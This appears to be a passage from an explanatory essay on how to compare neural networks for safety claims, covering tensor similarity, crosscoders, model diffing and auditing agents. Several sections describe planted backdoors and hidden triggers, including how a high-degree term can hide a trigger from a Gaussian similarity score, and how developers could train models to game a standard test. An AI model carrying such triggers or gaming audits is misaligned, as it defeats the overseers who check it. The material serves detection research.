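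In the four-class example with $\rho = 10$, each model gives a wrong answer about once in 11,000 tries. If we sample 1,000 answers from each, there is an 83% chance that all 2,000 are correct and the two sets of results look identical. To tell the models apart, we would need enough errors to see that A sometimes mistakes cats for dogs, while B sometimes mistakes cats for cars.

If a language model gives a token a probability of one in a million, that token appears about once in a million samples at the same point in the same text. A tester can gradually find such unlikely outputs by sending one prompt repeatedly, but using more varied prompts reveals little about the unlikely outputs for each one. If the API returned log-probabilities for every token, the tester could subtract their average and compute the logit distance directly. Log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens would leave most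 directions undetermined in a model with thousands of dimensions.

Matching text is therefore evidence that two models behave alike on similar prompts, but only weak evidence that a probe trained on one will work on the other. Knowing that one model was trained from the other can be better evidence. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1.

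The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, the set of prompts used to train them. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so part of what carried over was a response to alarming language.

The successors started from the base models' weights, which probably explains why the probes worked without a map between the two sets of coordinates. The reasoning models also learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's text, but this experiment gives no evidence that a probe trained on DeepSeek-R1 would work on them.

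## Can models be compared without choosing any data?

Someone with the weights of two models could try to compare them without running either one. For networks that compute polynomials, a score can be calculated from the weights alone, and the maximum score shows that the two models compute the same function on every possible input, up to a constant factor. Any lower score still depends on a distribution of inputs, but that distribution comes from the formula instead of a dataset.

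### Why raw weights mislead

The simplest approach is to list each model's weights and compute the cosine between the two lists. This fails even for tiny networks. Consider

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. If we list each neuron's two incoming weights and then its outgoing weight, the network is (1, 0, 3, 0, 2, 1). Swapping the two neurons gives (0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 3). Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives (10, 0, 0.3, 0, 2, 1). All three networks compute the same function, but the cosine between the original list and either of the others is only 0.40.

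Swapping neurons leaves a network's output unchanged whatever nonlinear function the neurons apply. Rescaling does so only if multiplying the function's input by a positive number multiplies its output correspondingly, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains. ReLU has this property, but the S-shaped function tanh doesn't. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists other changes that preserve the output. In a tanh network, we can flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron. In a transformer, we can reorder the attention heads, or apply an invertible matrix to the values that a head copies and undo it in the head's output weights.

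We could try to remove these differences first, for example by rescaling every ReLU neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and then sorting the neurons. Kutomanov (2026) warns in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* that sorting is unstable, because a tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of two similar neurons. Rescaling and sorting can also miss equivalences between ReLU networks. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a neuron with no incoming weight, which outputs 0 whether its bias (an added constant) is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one bias into the other.

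Other changes preserve the outputs only on particular data. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-10)$ outputs 0 whenever $x_1$ is at most 10, so changing its outgoing weights doesn't affect the model's outputs on a dataset with no larger values of $x_1$. Whether two sets of weights are equivalent can therefore depend on the reference distribution too.

### Tensor similarity

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a score called tensor similarity, which compares the functions that two networks' weights define. It applies to networks that use multiplication in place of functions such as ReLU. The calculation has three steps.

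1. Write each network as a polynomial. A bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums of its inputs, multiplies them in pairs, and takes weighted sums of the products. If $L$ and $R$ hold the weights of the first two sets and $D$ holds the output weights, then output $i$ is
$$f_i(x)=\sum_{j,k}A_{ijk}\,x_j x_k, \qquad A_{ijk}=\sum_h D_{ih}L_{hj}R_{hk}.$$
The three-dimensional table $A$ is a tensor. Reordering or rescaling the hidden neurons doesn't change it. (An extra input fixed at 1 provides the linear and constant terms.)
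2. Symmetrize the tensors. One network might store the product $x_1x_2$ as $A_{i12}=1$ and another as $A_{i21}=1$. The two tables have a cosine of 0, although the functions are the same. Replacing $A_{ijk}$ and $A_{ikj}$ with their average puts ½ in both places in both networks.
3. Compute a cosine between the two tensors, with the coefficients weighted so that it equals
$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}},$$
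where the inputs are independent and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

We don't have to draw any Gaussian inputs, because the averages have exact formulas. For one layer without the extra input, if $B$ is the symmetrized tensor of $g$, the numerator is

$$\sum_i\Big(2\sum_{j,k}A_{ijk}B_{ijk}+\sum_j A_{ijj}\sum_k B_{ikk}\Big).$$

The score has no sampling error. A score of 1 means that one function is a positive multiple of the other under the Gaussian, and two polynomials that match under the Gaussian must match everywhere.

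Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so ten layers give degree 1,024, with far too many coefficients to write out. For deeper networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore work through the two networks one layer at a time, symmetrizing each layer separately. In an online post, also titled *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, they call this a very tight approximation.

The layer-by-layer method can still badly underestimate similarity. Suppose one network squares $x_1$ and $x_2$ in its first layer and multiplies the results in its second, while another multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first and then squares the result. Both compute $x_1^2x_2^2$, but the method gives them a similarity of 0 because no first-layer output of one network overlaps with that of the other. For deep networks, a score of 1 still means that the functions are proportional, but a low score doesn't prove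 that they differ.

### Detecting a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the score on a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. They trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognize digits in photographs of house numbers. They then continued training with a small black diamond in the corner of 10% of the images and labeled those images as 9. Afterward, the network classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, and its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%.

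They saved copies of the network throughout training and compared every pair. To measure how clearly a score distinguished copies saved before the attack from those saved after it, they took the average similarity between copies on the same side of the attack and subtracted the average similarity between copies on opposite sides.

| Basis of comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
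| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs works best if we know the trigger. The score for the "9" output alone benefits from hindsight, since a tester wouldn't know which digit the attacker had chosen. The researchers concede in their post that picking 9 in advance "would be cheating", although they expect tracing the change to particular parameters would point mostly to 9.

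The fairest comparison is with raw weights, over which tensor similarity has a modest advantage (0.24 versus 0.15). Raw weights did reasonably well because all the copies came from one training run, and ordinary training doesn't arbitrarily reorder neurons. Shuffling the neurons after the attack would have made the raw weights look very different even where the function was the same, but it would not have changed tensor similarity.

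Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the result. In a related experiment on the same images, the part of the tensor for "9" changed sharply when the researchers removed that digit from the training data, but not when they continued training on all ten digits. A tester would still need a copy of the network from before the attack, and the score doesn't show whether a change is harmful.

### Can ordinary networks use this score?

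Current language models mostly use functions that aren't polynomials, such as the softmax in attention, so tensor similarity doesn't apply to them directly. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, tested how much performance models would lose by switching to polynomial functions. At about 500 million parameters, the bilinear language model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss as the standard one. After allowing for differences in speed and size, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention. These models still used a non-polynomial normalization for their queries and keys, so they don't fully meet tensor similarity's requirements. The language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared across training had only 2.9 million parameters.

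Another option is to approximate ordinary networks by polynomials and compare the polynomials. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best approximation for networks with one hidden layer, assuming the inputs are Gaussian. For a network trained on handwritten digits, quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs.

But the approximation depends on the Gaussian we choose. For inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best quadratic approximation to a single ReLU is

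$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\approx 0.2\,\sigma+0.5\,x+\frac{0.2}{\sigma}\,x^2.$$

The coefficient of $x^2$ is 0.2 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.07 at $\sigma = 3$. We have to know something about the data to choose a suitable $\sigma$. For the handwritten digits, Belrose and Rigg used a mixture of Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the ten classes of images.

### The Gaussian is a reference distribution

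The post describes tensor similarity as using no data, which is true of the calculation. But the Gaussian is a reference distribution like any other. Take $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=x-0.1x^3$. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine between them is

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g)=\frac{1-0.3\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1-0.6\,\sigma^2+0.15\,\sigma^4}}.$$

We can also compare $f$ with $h(x)=x^3$:

| Standard deviation of inputs | Similarity of $f$ and $g$ | Similarity of $f$ and $h$ |
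|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | −0.61 | 0.77 |

The functions $f$ and $g$ have opposite signs when $x$ is above 3.16 or below −3.16. This happens for 0.2% of inputs when the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and for 29% when they have a standard deviation of 3. At the default standard deviation of 1, we would conclude that $g$ is nearly the same as $f$ and closer to it than $h$ is, but both conclusions reverse at a standard deviation of 3.

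A score just below 1 also doesn't rule out a backdoor. Suppose $f$ has a typical output of size 1, and $g$ adds a small term that depends on ten of the inputs:

$$g(x)=f(x)+0.01\,x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}.$$

If $f$ is uncorrelated with this product, the similarity is 0.99995. But if all ten inputs equal 3, the two outputs differ by 590. An attacker can supply such an input at will, even though the Gaussian almost never produces one. An attacker can't hide a backdoor this way in a one-layer network because the network's polynomial has degree 2, so the house-number test doesn't show how well the method would work on deeper networks.

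### Do real inputs behave like Gaussian ones?

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked whether tensor similarity predicts agreement on other distributions. They trained one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine distributions in turn, and correlated tensor similarity with the cosine between the networks' outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions. It was 0.61 for the ninth, where the fourth number was always −10, which made many of the weights irrelevant to the answer.

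In six of the eight successes, the networks had reached only about 50% accuracy or less, because a one-layer network of this kind can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$. The failure may also be more typical of real data than the successes. Photographs and text vary mostly in a small number of directions, so a network may have many weights that matter for Gaussian inputs but hardly ever for real ones.

This problem could be large in another of their experiments, in which they trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Its input is 226 values, all 0 except for a single 1 in each half. The network multiplies pairs of these values, but in about half of the possible pairs, both values come from the same half of the input, so they are never both 1. The coefficients for those pairs can't affect any answer, yet they count toward tensor similarity.

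The similarity between successive copies of this network kept changing after it had learned to add perfectly. Some of the change may have been in coefficients that no valid input uses, but probably not all of it, since the network's loss and the frequencies it used to represent the numbers also kept changing.

A reader of the post raised the same concern about language models, where differences on random strings could dominate the score. One of the researchers replied that detecting such differences is an advantage, but added that we could weight the tensors by the covariance matrix of a dataset we care about. This would resemble how Bushnaq and colleagues compared attention heads. A Gaussian with that covariance makes the fewest further assumptions once we have fixed the mean and covariance, which Belrose and Rigg offer as a reason to use it. But the mean and covariance come from a dataset,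 and the Gaussian leaves out everything else about the dataset, including rare clusters of unusual inputs.

If we are concerned about a hidden trigger that could be anywhere, a broad Gaussian is a reasonable choice, because a dataset of ordinary inputs may not contain the trigger. If we want to know whether two models process ordinary text alike, the dataset's own covariance is more relevant.

### Activation regions in ReLU networks

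Kutomanov proposed a measure for ReLU networks in April 2026. A ReLU neuron's output is positive in one region of its input space, called the activation region, and 0 everywhere else. This region doesn't change when we rescale the neuron or reorder the neurons.

The distance between two neurons is 1 minus the fraction of their combined activation region where both are active. To compare two layers, Kutomanov pairs up their neurons to minimize the total distance, then averages the distances.

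Activation regions usually extend forever, so we have to set a boundary to measure them. Suppose one neuron is active when $x > 0$ and another when $x > 1$. Their regions have lengths 10 and 9 between −10 and 10, so the distance is $1 - 9/10 = 0.1$. If we measure between −2 and 2 instead, the lengths are 2 and 1, and the distance is 0.5.

Even with a boundary, calculating these sizes exactly is infeasible when there are many inputs, so the method still samples data. In the published experiment, two networks with 32 hidden neurons learned to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. Kutomanov compared them on 16,000 points spread over a square from −10 to 10 in each direction and found an average distance of 0.17. The ellipse covers about 9% of this square, so most of the sampled points are outside it. Kutomanov interprets 0.17 as fairly high similarity, but two matched neurons had a distance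 of 0.83. A comparison with random networks would make the average easier to interpret.

The measure also does not depend on outgoing weights. If we reverse the sign of every outgoing weight in a network, each neuron keeps the same activation region, so the distance between the original and modified hidden layers is 0, even though their contributions to the output have opposite signs.

Kutomanov acknowledges that the results "critically depend" on the sample, and calculates that estimating how often each neuron is active, to within 5 percentage points, would take about two million points for a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 neurons. A neuron that responds only to a rare trigger could still be inactive at every sampled point, in which case the method would exclude it from the comparison.

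## Which reference distribution should a safety comparison use?

The reference distribution should depend on the claim we want to make. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model and wants to know whether it is still safe. To claim that ordinary users will see no change, the company needs a sample of their requests. To claim that an old deception probe still works, it needs examples of the deception the probe has to catch. Neither sample is enough to claim that the model has no hidden trigger, because the trigger may not appear in either.

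Model diffing compares a model with its fine-tuned version, and is named after the "diff" that programmers use to review changes to software. Researchers hope an auditor who already trusts the original model will need to check only what changed.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models and is meant to show what changed between them, which scores such as CKA don't. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept and is active on only a few tokens. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

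For each token, let $a$ be the original model's activation vector and $b$ the fine-tuned model's at the same layer. The crosscoder reads both vectors and gives each feature $j$ a strength $f_j \ge 0$. It then tries to rebuild both vectors from the same strengths:

$$\hat a=\sum_j f_j\,u_j, \qquad \hat b=\sum_j f_j\,v_j.$$

(I have left out the constant terms.) Each feature has a vector $u_j$ for the original model and another, $v_j$, for the fine-tuned one. Training minimizes

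$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lVert b-\hat b\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert u_j\rVert+\lVert v_j\rVert\big)\Big].$$

The last term, an L1 penalty, discourages the crosscoder from using many features at once. If a feature helps rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, $u_j$ should shrink to zero. We can therefore sort features into original-only, shared and fine-tuned-only by comparing the lengths of their two vectors.

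Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model. Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret.

The crosscoder's training objective is an average over a particular collection of text, so the choice of text affects what the crosscoder learns. Suppose a shared feature is active on one token in 100, and an equally strong fine-tuned-only feature is active on one in 10,000. Learning the shared feature reduces the error about 200 times as much, because it is active 100 times as often and improves the reconstruction of both models. A dictionary with limited room will probably leave out the rare feature. If a crosscoder finds no new feature for requests about weapons, that is weak evidence that fine-tuning added none, unless the training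 text contained many such requests.

### Thousands of false chat-only features

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on 100 million tokens of web pages from FineWeb and 100 million from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of people's conversations with various chatbots. Of these features, 3,176 appeared to be chat-only, but most of them turned out to be present in the base model too.

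The L1 penalty causes this error in two ways. First, it can shrink a weak vector to zero. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.25 to the base model's. For a contribution of true length $c$, the crosscoder's optimal length $x$ minimizes $(c-x)^2+\lambda x$, which gives $x = c-\lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the two lengths become 0.7 and 0, so the feature looks chat-only.

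The other is that the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate features, one per model, that are active on the same tokens, so training the crosscoder doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the models sometimes represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

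To identify false chat-only features, they developed a test called latent scaling. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, give a simple version. Take the feature's chat vector $v_j$ and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta_j=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,v_j-h(x_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the base model's activation in one calculation and the chat model's in the other. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple should be near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for a shared one.

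Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, here 100 per token on average. This removes the pressure to shorten weak vectors, and splitting a shared feature in two now uses up two of the available places. With the same models and text, the counts changed greatly:

| Features | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
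| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

The remaining features fell between these categories. Minder and colleagues also compared the new crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-leaning features with the original 3,176, and more of the new ones passed the latent scaling test. The surviving chat-only features included one for harmful requests and one for false statements by the user.

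A safety comparison therefore needs both a good reference distribution and a training objective that doesn't create false differences. Minder and colleagues ran the latent scaling test on 50 million tokens from the crosscoder's own training text, a mix of web pages and conversations. A feature that passes the test is chat-specific on that mix, but could still be active in the base model on other text.

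Even an accurate list of chat-only features can leave out much of what fine-tuning changed. Dumas and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, then added the change that each dictionary captured. This closed about 60% of the gap to the chat model's real outputs with the crosscoder, and 88% with a dictionary trained directly on the difference $b-a$.

### The format counts too

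Chat models receive special template tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of their chat-only features were active mainly on these tokens. They also ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, keeping the chat model's own activations only at template tokens. The outputs were at least as close to the chat model's normal outputs as when they added roughly 1,600 of the most chat-specific features at every token.

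In an earlier experiment on the same two models, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues left these tokens out. They used plain speaker labels because the official template often broke the base model, although they suspected that some chat features depended on the template. Only 265 of their 16,384 features (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% for the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. The missing template may explain part of the difference, but Kissane and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary. A comparison meant to cover deployment should use the deployed format, even if the base model handles it badly.

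### Detecting a change on unrelated text

An auditor without the fine-tuning data can sometimes use unrelated text to find out what fine-tuning changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues studied 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. Some were trained to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, some gave risky financial advice, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

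They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into words, then added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. For the cake model, the words included "culinary", and the model began writing about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

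An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had learned. With these results and up to five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

This works because all the documents in a narrow fine-tuning set share a subject, so the model can reduce its training loss by always encoding that subject. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector of length $v$ to the activations on a share $p$ of inputs. In an average over $n$ texts, the change has size $pv$ and the noise is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the ordinary spread of the differences in that direction. With 10,000 texts, the noise is about $\sigma/100$. A change on every input is easy to detect even if $v$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, but a change on one input in 10,000 would exceed the noise only if $v$ were more than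 100 times $\sigma$.

CKA would miss the change that this method detects best. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, CKA between the two models is 1, because CKA subtracts each model's mean activation. CCA and Procrustes distance also miss this change when we center the activations first, as is usual.

The traces faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably, and broad chat training left few or none. Finding no trace on unrelated text is therefore only weak evidence that nothing changed, although finding one is strong evidence of a change.

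*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gets further by comparing the two models' logits. At each position in a web text, it lists the tokens whose logits rose most between the original and the fine-tuned model, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. For example, the logit for "cake" might rise throughout an article about football but stay too low for the word to appear in the text the model writes. The method found more relevant tokens than average activation differences did, even with two ordinary documents mixed in for every fine-tuning document. On a model with many planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of them.

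### Ordinary traffic and particular uses

Unrelated text can show that something changed, but not how much the change matters in use. The obvious reference for measuring that is a random sample of deployment traffic, in which each kind of request is weighted by how often users make it.

The main weakness of a traffic sample is that it can miss rare requests. If a kind of request makes up one in 10,000, we need a random sample of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including even one. It is better to collect more of these requests on purpose and report their score separately than to rely on a larger random sample. A traffic sample also goes out of date as users find new things to do with a model.

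The replies in a stored conversation may come from a different model than the ones being compared. Minder and colleagues point out that the replies in LMSYS-Chat are unlike what Gemma would write, so for their main test of how features affect outputs, they had the chat model answer 512 requests itself. They found the same pattern on LMSYS-Chat. The choice of replies therefore made little difference in their test, but it could matter more for a model with an unusual style.

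A probe is usually used for a narrower task than the whole model, so the best reference distribution for it is the data it will run on. But that data covers only the failures we already know to look for. A probe that works on last year's examples of insider trading may miss a new way of concealing it.

### Behavior that training can reach

Training a policy on a reward model makes some rare responses common. We should therefore compare the reward model with the intended reward on responses from policies at several stages of training, and on the responses that the reward model scores highest out of a large number.

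We can't sample from the final policy before it exists, which is the basic problem with this reference. A longer training run or a different optimizer may also produce behavior that a trial run didn't. So checks during training are more useful than one large comparison at the start.

The same idea helps after fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned model's own writing is more likely to show what it learned. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added such text to the usual web pages and conversations. They had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the results. They also changed the training objective so that part of the dictionary had to explain the difference between the models.

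Their crosscoder found a feature that controlled the planted behavior in all ten of their model organisms, while the best older crosscoder did so in six. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new text and how much from the new objective. Leaving out the fine-tuning data made no important difference, so an auditor without that data could still use the method.

### Separate results for separate domains

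Claiming that two models are alike in general requires testing them on many kinds of input and reporting each result separately. Suppose a lie detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on five kinds of lie and 0.55 on a sixth. Its average of 0.92 looks good, but the detector is nearly useless on the sixth kind. The truth probes that failed on sycophantic lying had a similar problem.

Someone still has to choose the domains, and the models may differ on inputs outside all of them. Kocher and colleagues found FineWeb sufficient for most of the models they studied. But when a model's behavior depended on the language of the request, FineWeb missed behaviors that a multilingual collection revealed, and a list of twenty subjects, all in English, would have the same gap.

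### Inputs on which the models disagree

Two good models agree on most ordinary inputs, so a random sample contains little evidence about how they differ. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) proposed searching for inputs on which the models clearly disagree, and used those inputs to test which image classifiers classify images most like people do.

For a pair of classes, say 7 and 3, they look for an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3. The controversiality score of an image $x$ is

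$$\min\{p_A(7\mid x),\;1-p_A(3\mid x),\;p_B(3\mid x),\;1-p_B(7\mid x)\}.$$

The models here can detect several digits in one image, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If A gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.1, while B gives 3 a probability of 0.8 and 7 a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that reached 0.75.

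They made 720 such images for nine digit classifiers and showed them to 30 people, along with 100 ordinary images of digits. Over the whole set, a model that learns what images of each digit look like predicted people's answers best. On the ordinary images alone, models that learn only to tell the digits apart did better. In a second experiment with small photographs, the best model overall again lost its lead on ordinary images. So which model counts as most human-like depends on whether we care about familiar images or strange ones.

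When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, but we need people or some other judge to tell us which. One clear, repeatable disagreement is enough to refute a claim that the models are the same, even without a judge. For internal representations, we could similarly search for pairs of inputs that one model places close together and the other far apart.

We can't use these inputs to estimate how often two models disagree. If the models differ on 1% of requests and we search until we have 100 disagreements, they will disagree on every request we selected but agree on 99% of actual traffic. A failed search also doesn't prove that the models agree, because it may have started in the wrong place or stopped too early.

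Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches for rare differences between language models that a fixed set of prompts would miss. For up to ten rounds, the agent writes prompts, compares up to five replies from each model, and uses the results to choose the next prompts. In one comparison, it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when refusing requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm.

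### Broad synthetic inputs

If a trigger could be anywhere, we may want inputs that are as varied as possible and don't depend on what users have asked so far. One example is the Gaussian distribution used in tensor similarity, which helped to detect a planted backdoor. But a comparison using this distribution can miss rare triggers and pick up differences that never matter in use.

Synthetic prompts are more practical for language models. Anthropic built AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, and gave an auditing agent 13 combinations of tools. The most effective tools overall used another model to generate diverse prompts for the target. Tools that examine the target's internals sometimes helped, mainly with the easier models. This supports using varied prompts, but the model that writes them limits their variety. If it never misspells a word, its prompts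 won't reveal a behavior that is triggered by a misspelling.

### Cases where we know the answer

We can use any of these references to detect that two models differ. To check whether our method is right about the difference, we need cases where we know the answer independently, as we do with the acoustic map of vowels.

The simplest case is a comparison of two identical models. Kassem and colleagues ran their crosscoder on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every feature meant to capture differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, on a scale where 0.5 means the feature's vectors are equally long in both models. A score of 0.9 in a comparison of two different models would therefore be hard to dismiss as an artifact of the method. Google DeepMind did the same check with its agent and found a low rate of false differences.

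Planting a difference between two models tests whether a method will find it. The DeepMind researchers secretly instructed one copy of a model to change its behavior under certain conditions, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. One of the agent's runs described that rule almost perfectly, putting the limit at about 175 characters. The agent chooses its own inputs, but it still has a reference distribution, which depends partly on the 50 prompts its runs start from. The researchers expected triggers that were rarer among those prompts to be harder to find. None of the prompts contained spelling errors, and when misspelling was the trigger, one run reported only a difference in how the models answered questions about their own name.

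Testing a method on data with known answers can also show that a puzzling result comes from the method. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues noticed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that model-specific features tend to be active unusually often and respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial example with known shared and model-specific factors. The difference in how often features are active appeared when a dictionary of 1,024 features had to cover 700 factors, and disappeared when 4,096 features covered 450. So part of what looks like an effect of fine-tuning may come from a dictionary that is too small.

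Planted differences may not resemble real ones. Narrow fine-tuning leaves much clearer traces than ordinary chat training, so a method that succeeds on every model organism could still fail on a commercial model. Training can also change more than the researchers intended. The DeepMind agent examined a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. It missed this assumption, but correctly reported that the model gave shorter answers and was less likely to mention that it was an AI. The researchers attribute the failure to the model organism, which is partly fair, but an auditor of a real model would face the same problem if harmless side effects were more noticeable than the dangerous change.

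### One standard or several?

If every study used the same inputs, we could compare their results directly. For example, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares several methods on the same models' answers to a shared set of prompts, so differences between methods can't come from one having easier prompts. A fixed standard also prevents researchers from trying ten datasets and reporting the one they like best.

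That temptation matters even when the datasets differ only a little. Suppose a similarity score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across ten suitable datasets. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be about 0.08 above the average. A developer who wants to show that a new model is like a trusted one could raise the score by that much, without being dishonest, by finding reasons to prefer the highest-scoring dataset.

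Brain imaging research shows the risk of leaving such choices open. Khaous and Wisniewski cite a survey of 241 studies, nearly all of which used a unique analysis procedure. They also cite an experiment in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same data. No two teams chose the same procedure, and their results differed.

The mix of FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat is becoming a default for crosscoders. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses equal parts of the two to compare models from different companies, and Kassem and colleagues include both. Sharing data makes their results easier to compare, but it also means they miss the same things, such as behavior that appears only in other languages.

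Developers can also train for a standard. Tang and colleagues trained models to look unrelated to their originals on one set of prompts, and a developer could presumably train two models to match on a well-known test set.

Reporting results on a family of references guards against this, but only if researchers fix the family and the rule for passing before they see the scores. Otherwise they can choose a convenient family as easily as a convenient dataset. A rule that requires a high score on every reference gets harder to pass as the family grows. In the example above, the lowest of ten scores will be about 0.08 below the average by chance alone.

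I think a standard reference distribution is better for comparing methods, and a family of distributions is better for deciding whether to release a model. Ranking methods wrongly wastes some research time, but a release decision can go badly wrong because of one kind of input that the standard leaves out. A sensible compromise is to report results on a common test set in every study, add references chosen for the claim being tested, and base the release decision on those added references.

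### From claims to references

Each claim below also needs a baseline, which is the result we would expect from chance, from the method itself or from a suitable alternative. A search can refute the claim about hidden triggers but can't confirm it, so the most we can report is how often the same search finds triggers we planted.

| Safety claim | Reference distribution | Baseline | Result that would refute the claim |
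|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users will see no important change after fine-tuning | Recent traffic in the deployed chat format, with fresh replies from both models | The original model compared with itself on repeated replies | An important difference that is more common than in the baseline and appears again in new traffic |
| A deception probe built for the original model works on the fine-tuned one | Labeled examples from the setting where the probe will run, separated by kind of deception | A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model | The old probe misses many more cases than the new one for any kind of deception |
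| A reward model is safe to train on | Responses from several stages of training, plus those the reward model scores highest | The intended reward of the policy before training | The learned reward rises while the intended reward falls below its starting value |
| Two models represent harmful requests alike in every language the company serves | A set of harmful and harmless requests in each language, scored separately | Unrelated models, and untrained versions of the same models | In any language, a score no higher than the baselines |
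| Fine-tuning added no hidden trigger | Prompts that an agent finds by looking for disagreement, plus broad synthetic prompts | The same search on identical models and on models with planted triggers | One repeatable input that causes harmful behavior only in the fine-tuned model |
| A diffing method finds what fine-tuning changed | Models with known planted changes, including some trained on mostly ordinary data | Identical models, and an agent that can only question the models | The method misses planted changes, reports changes between identical models, or does no better than the agent |
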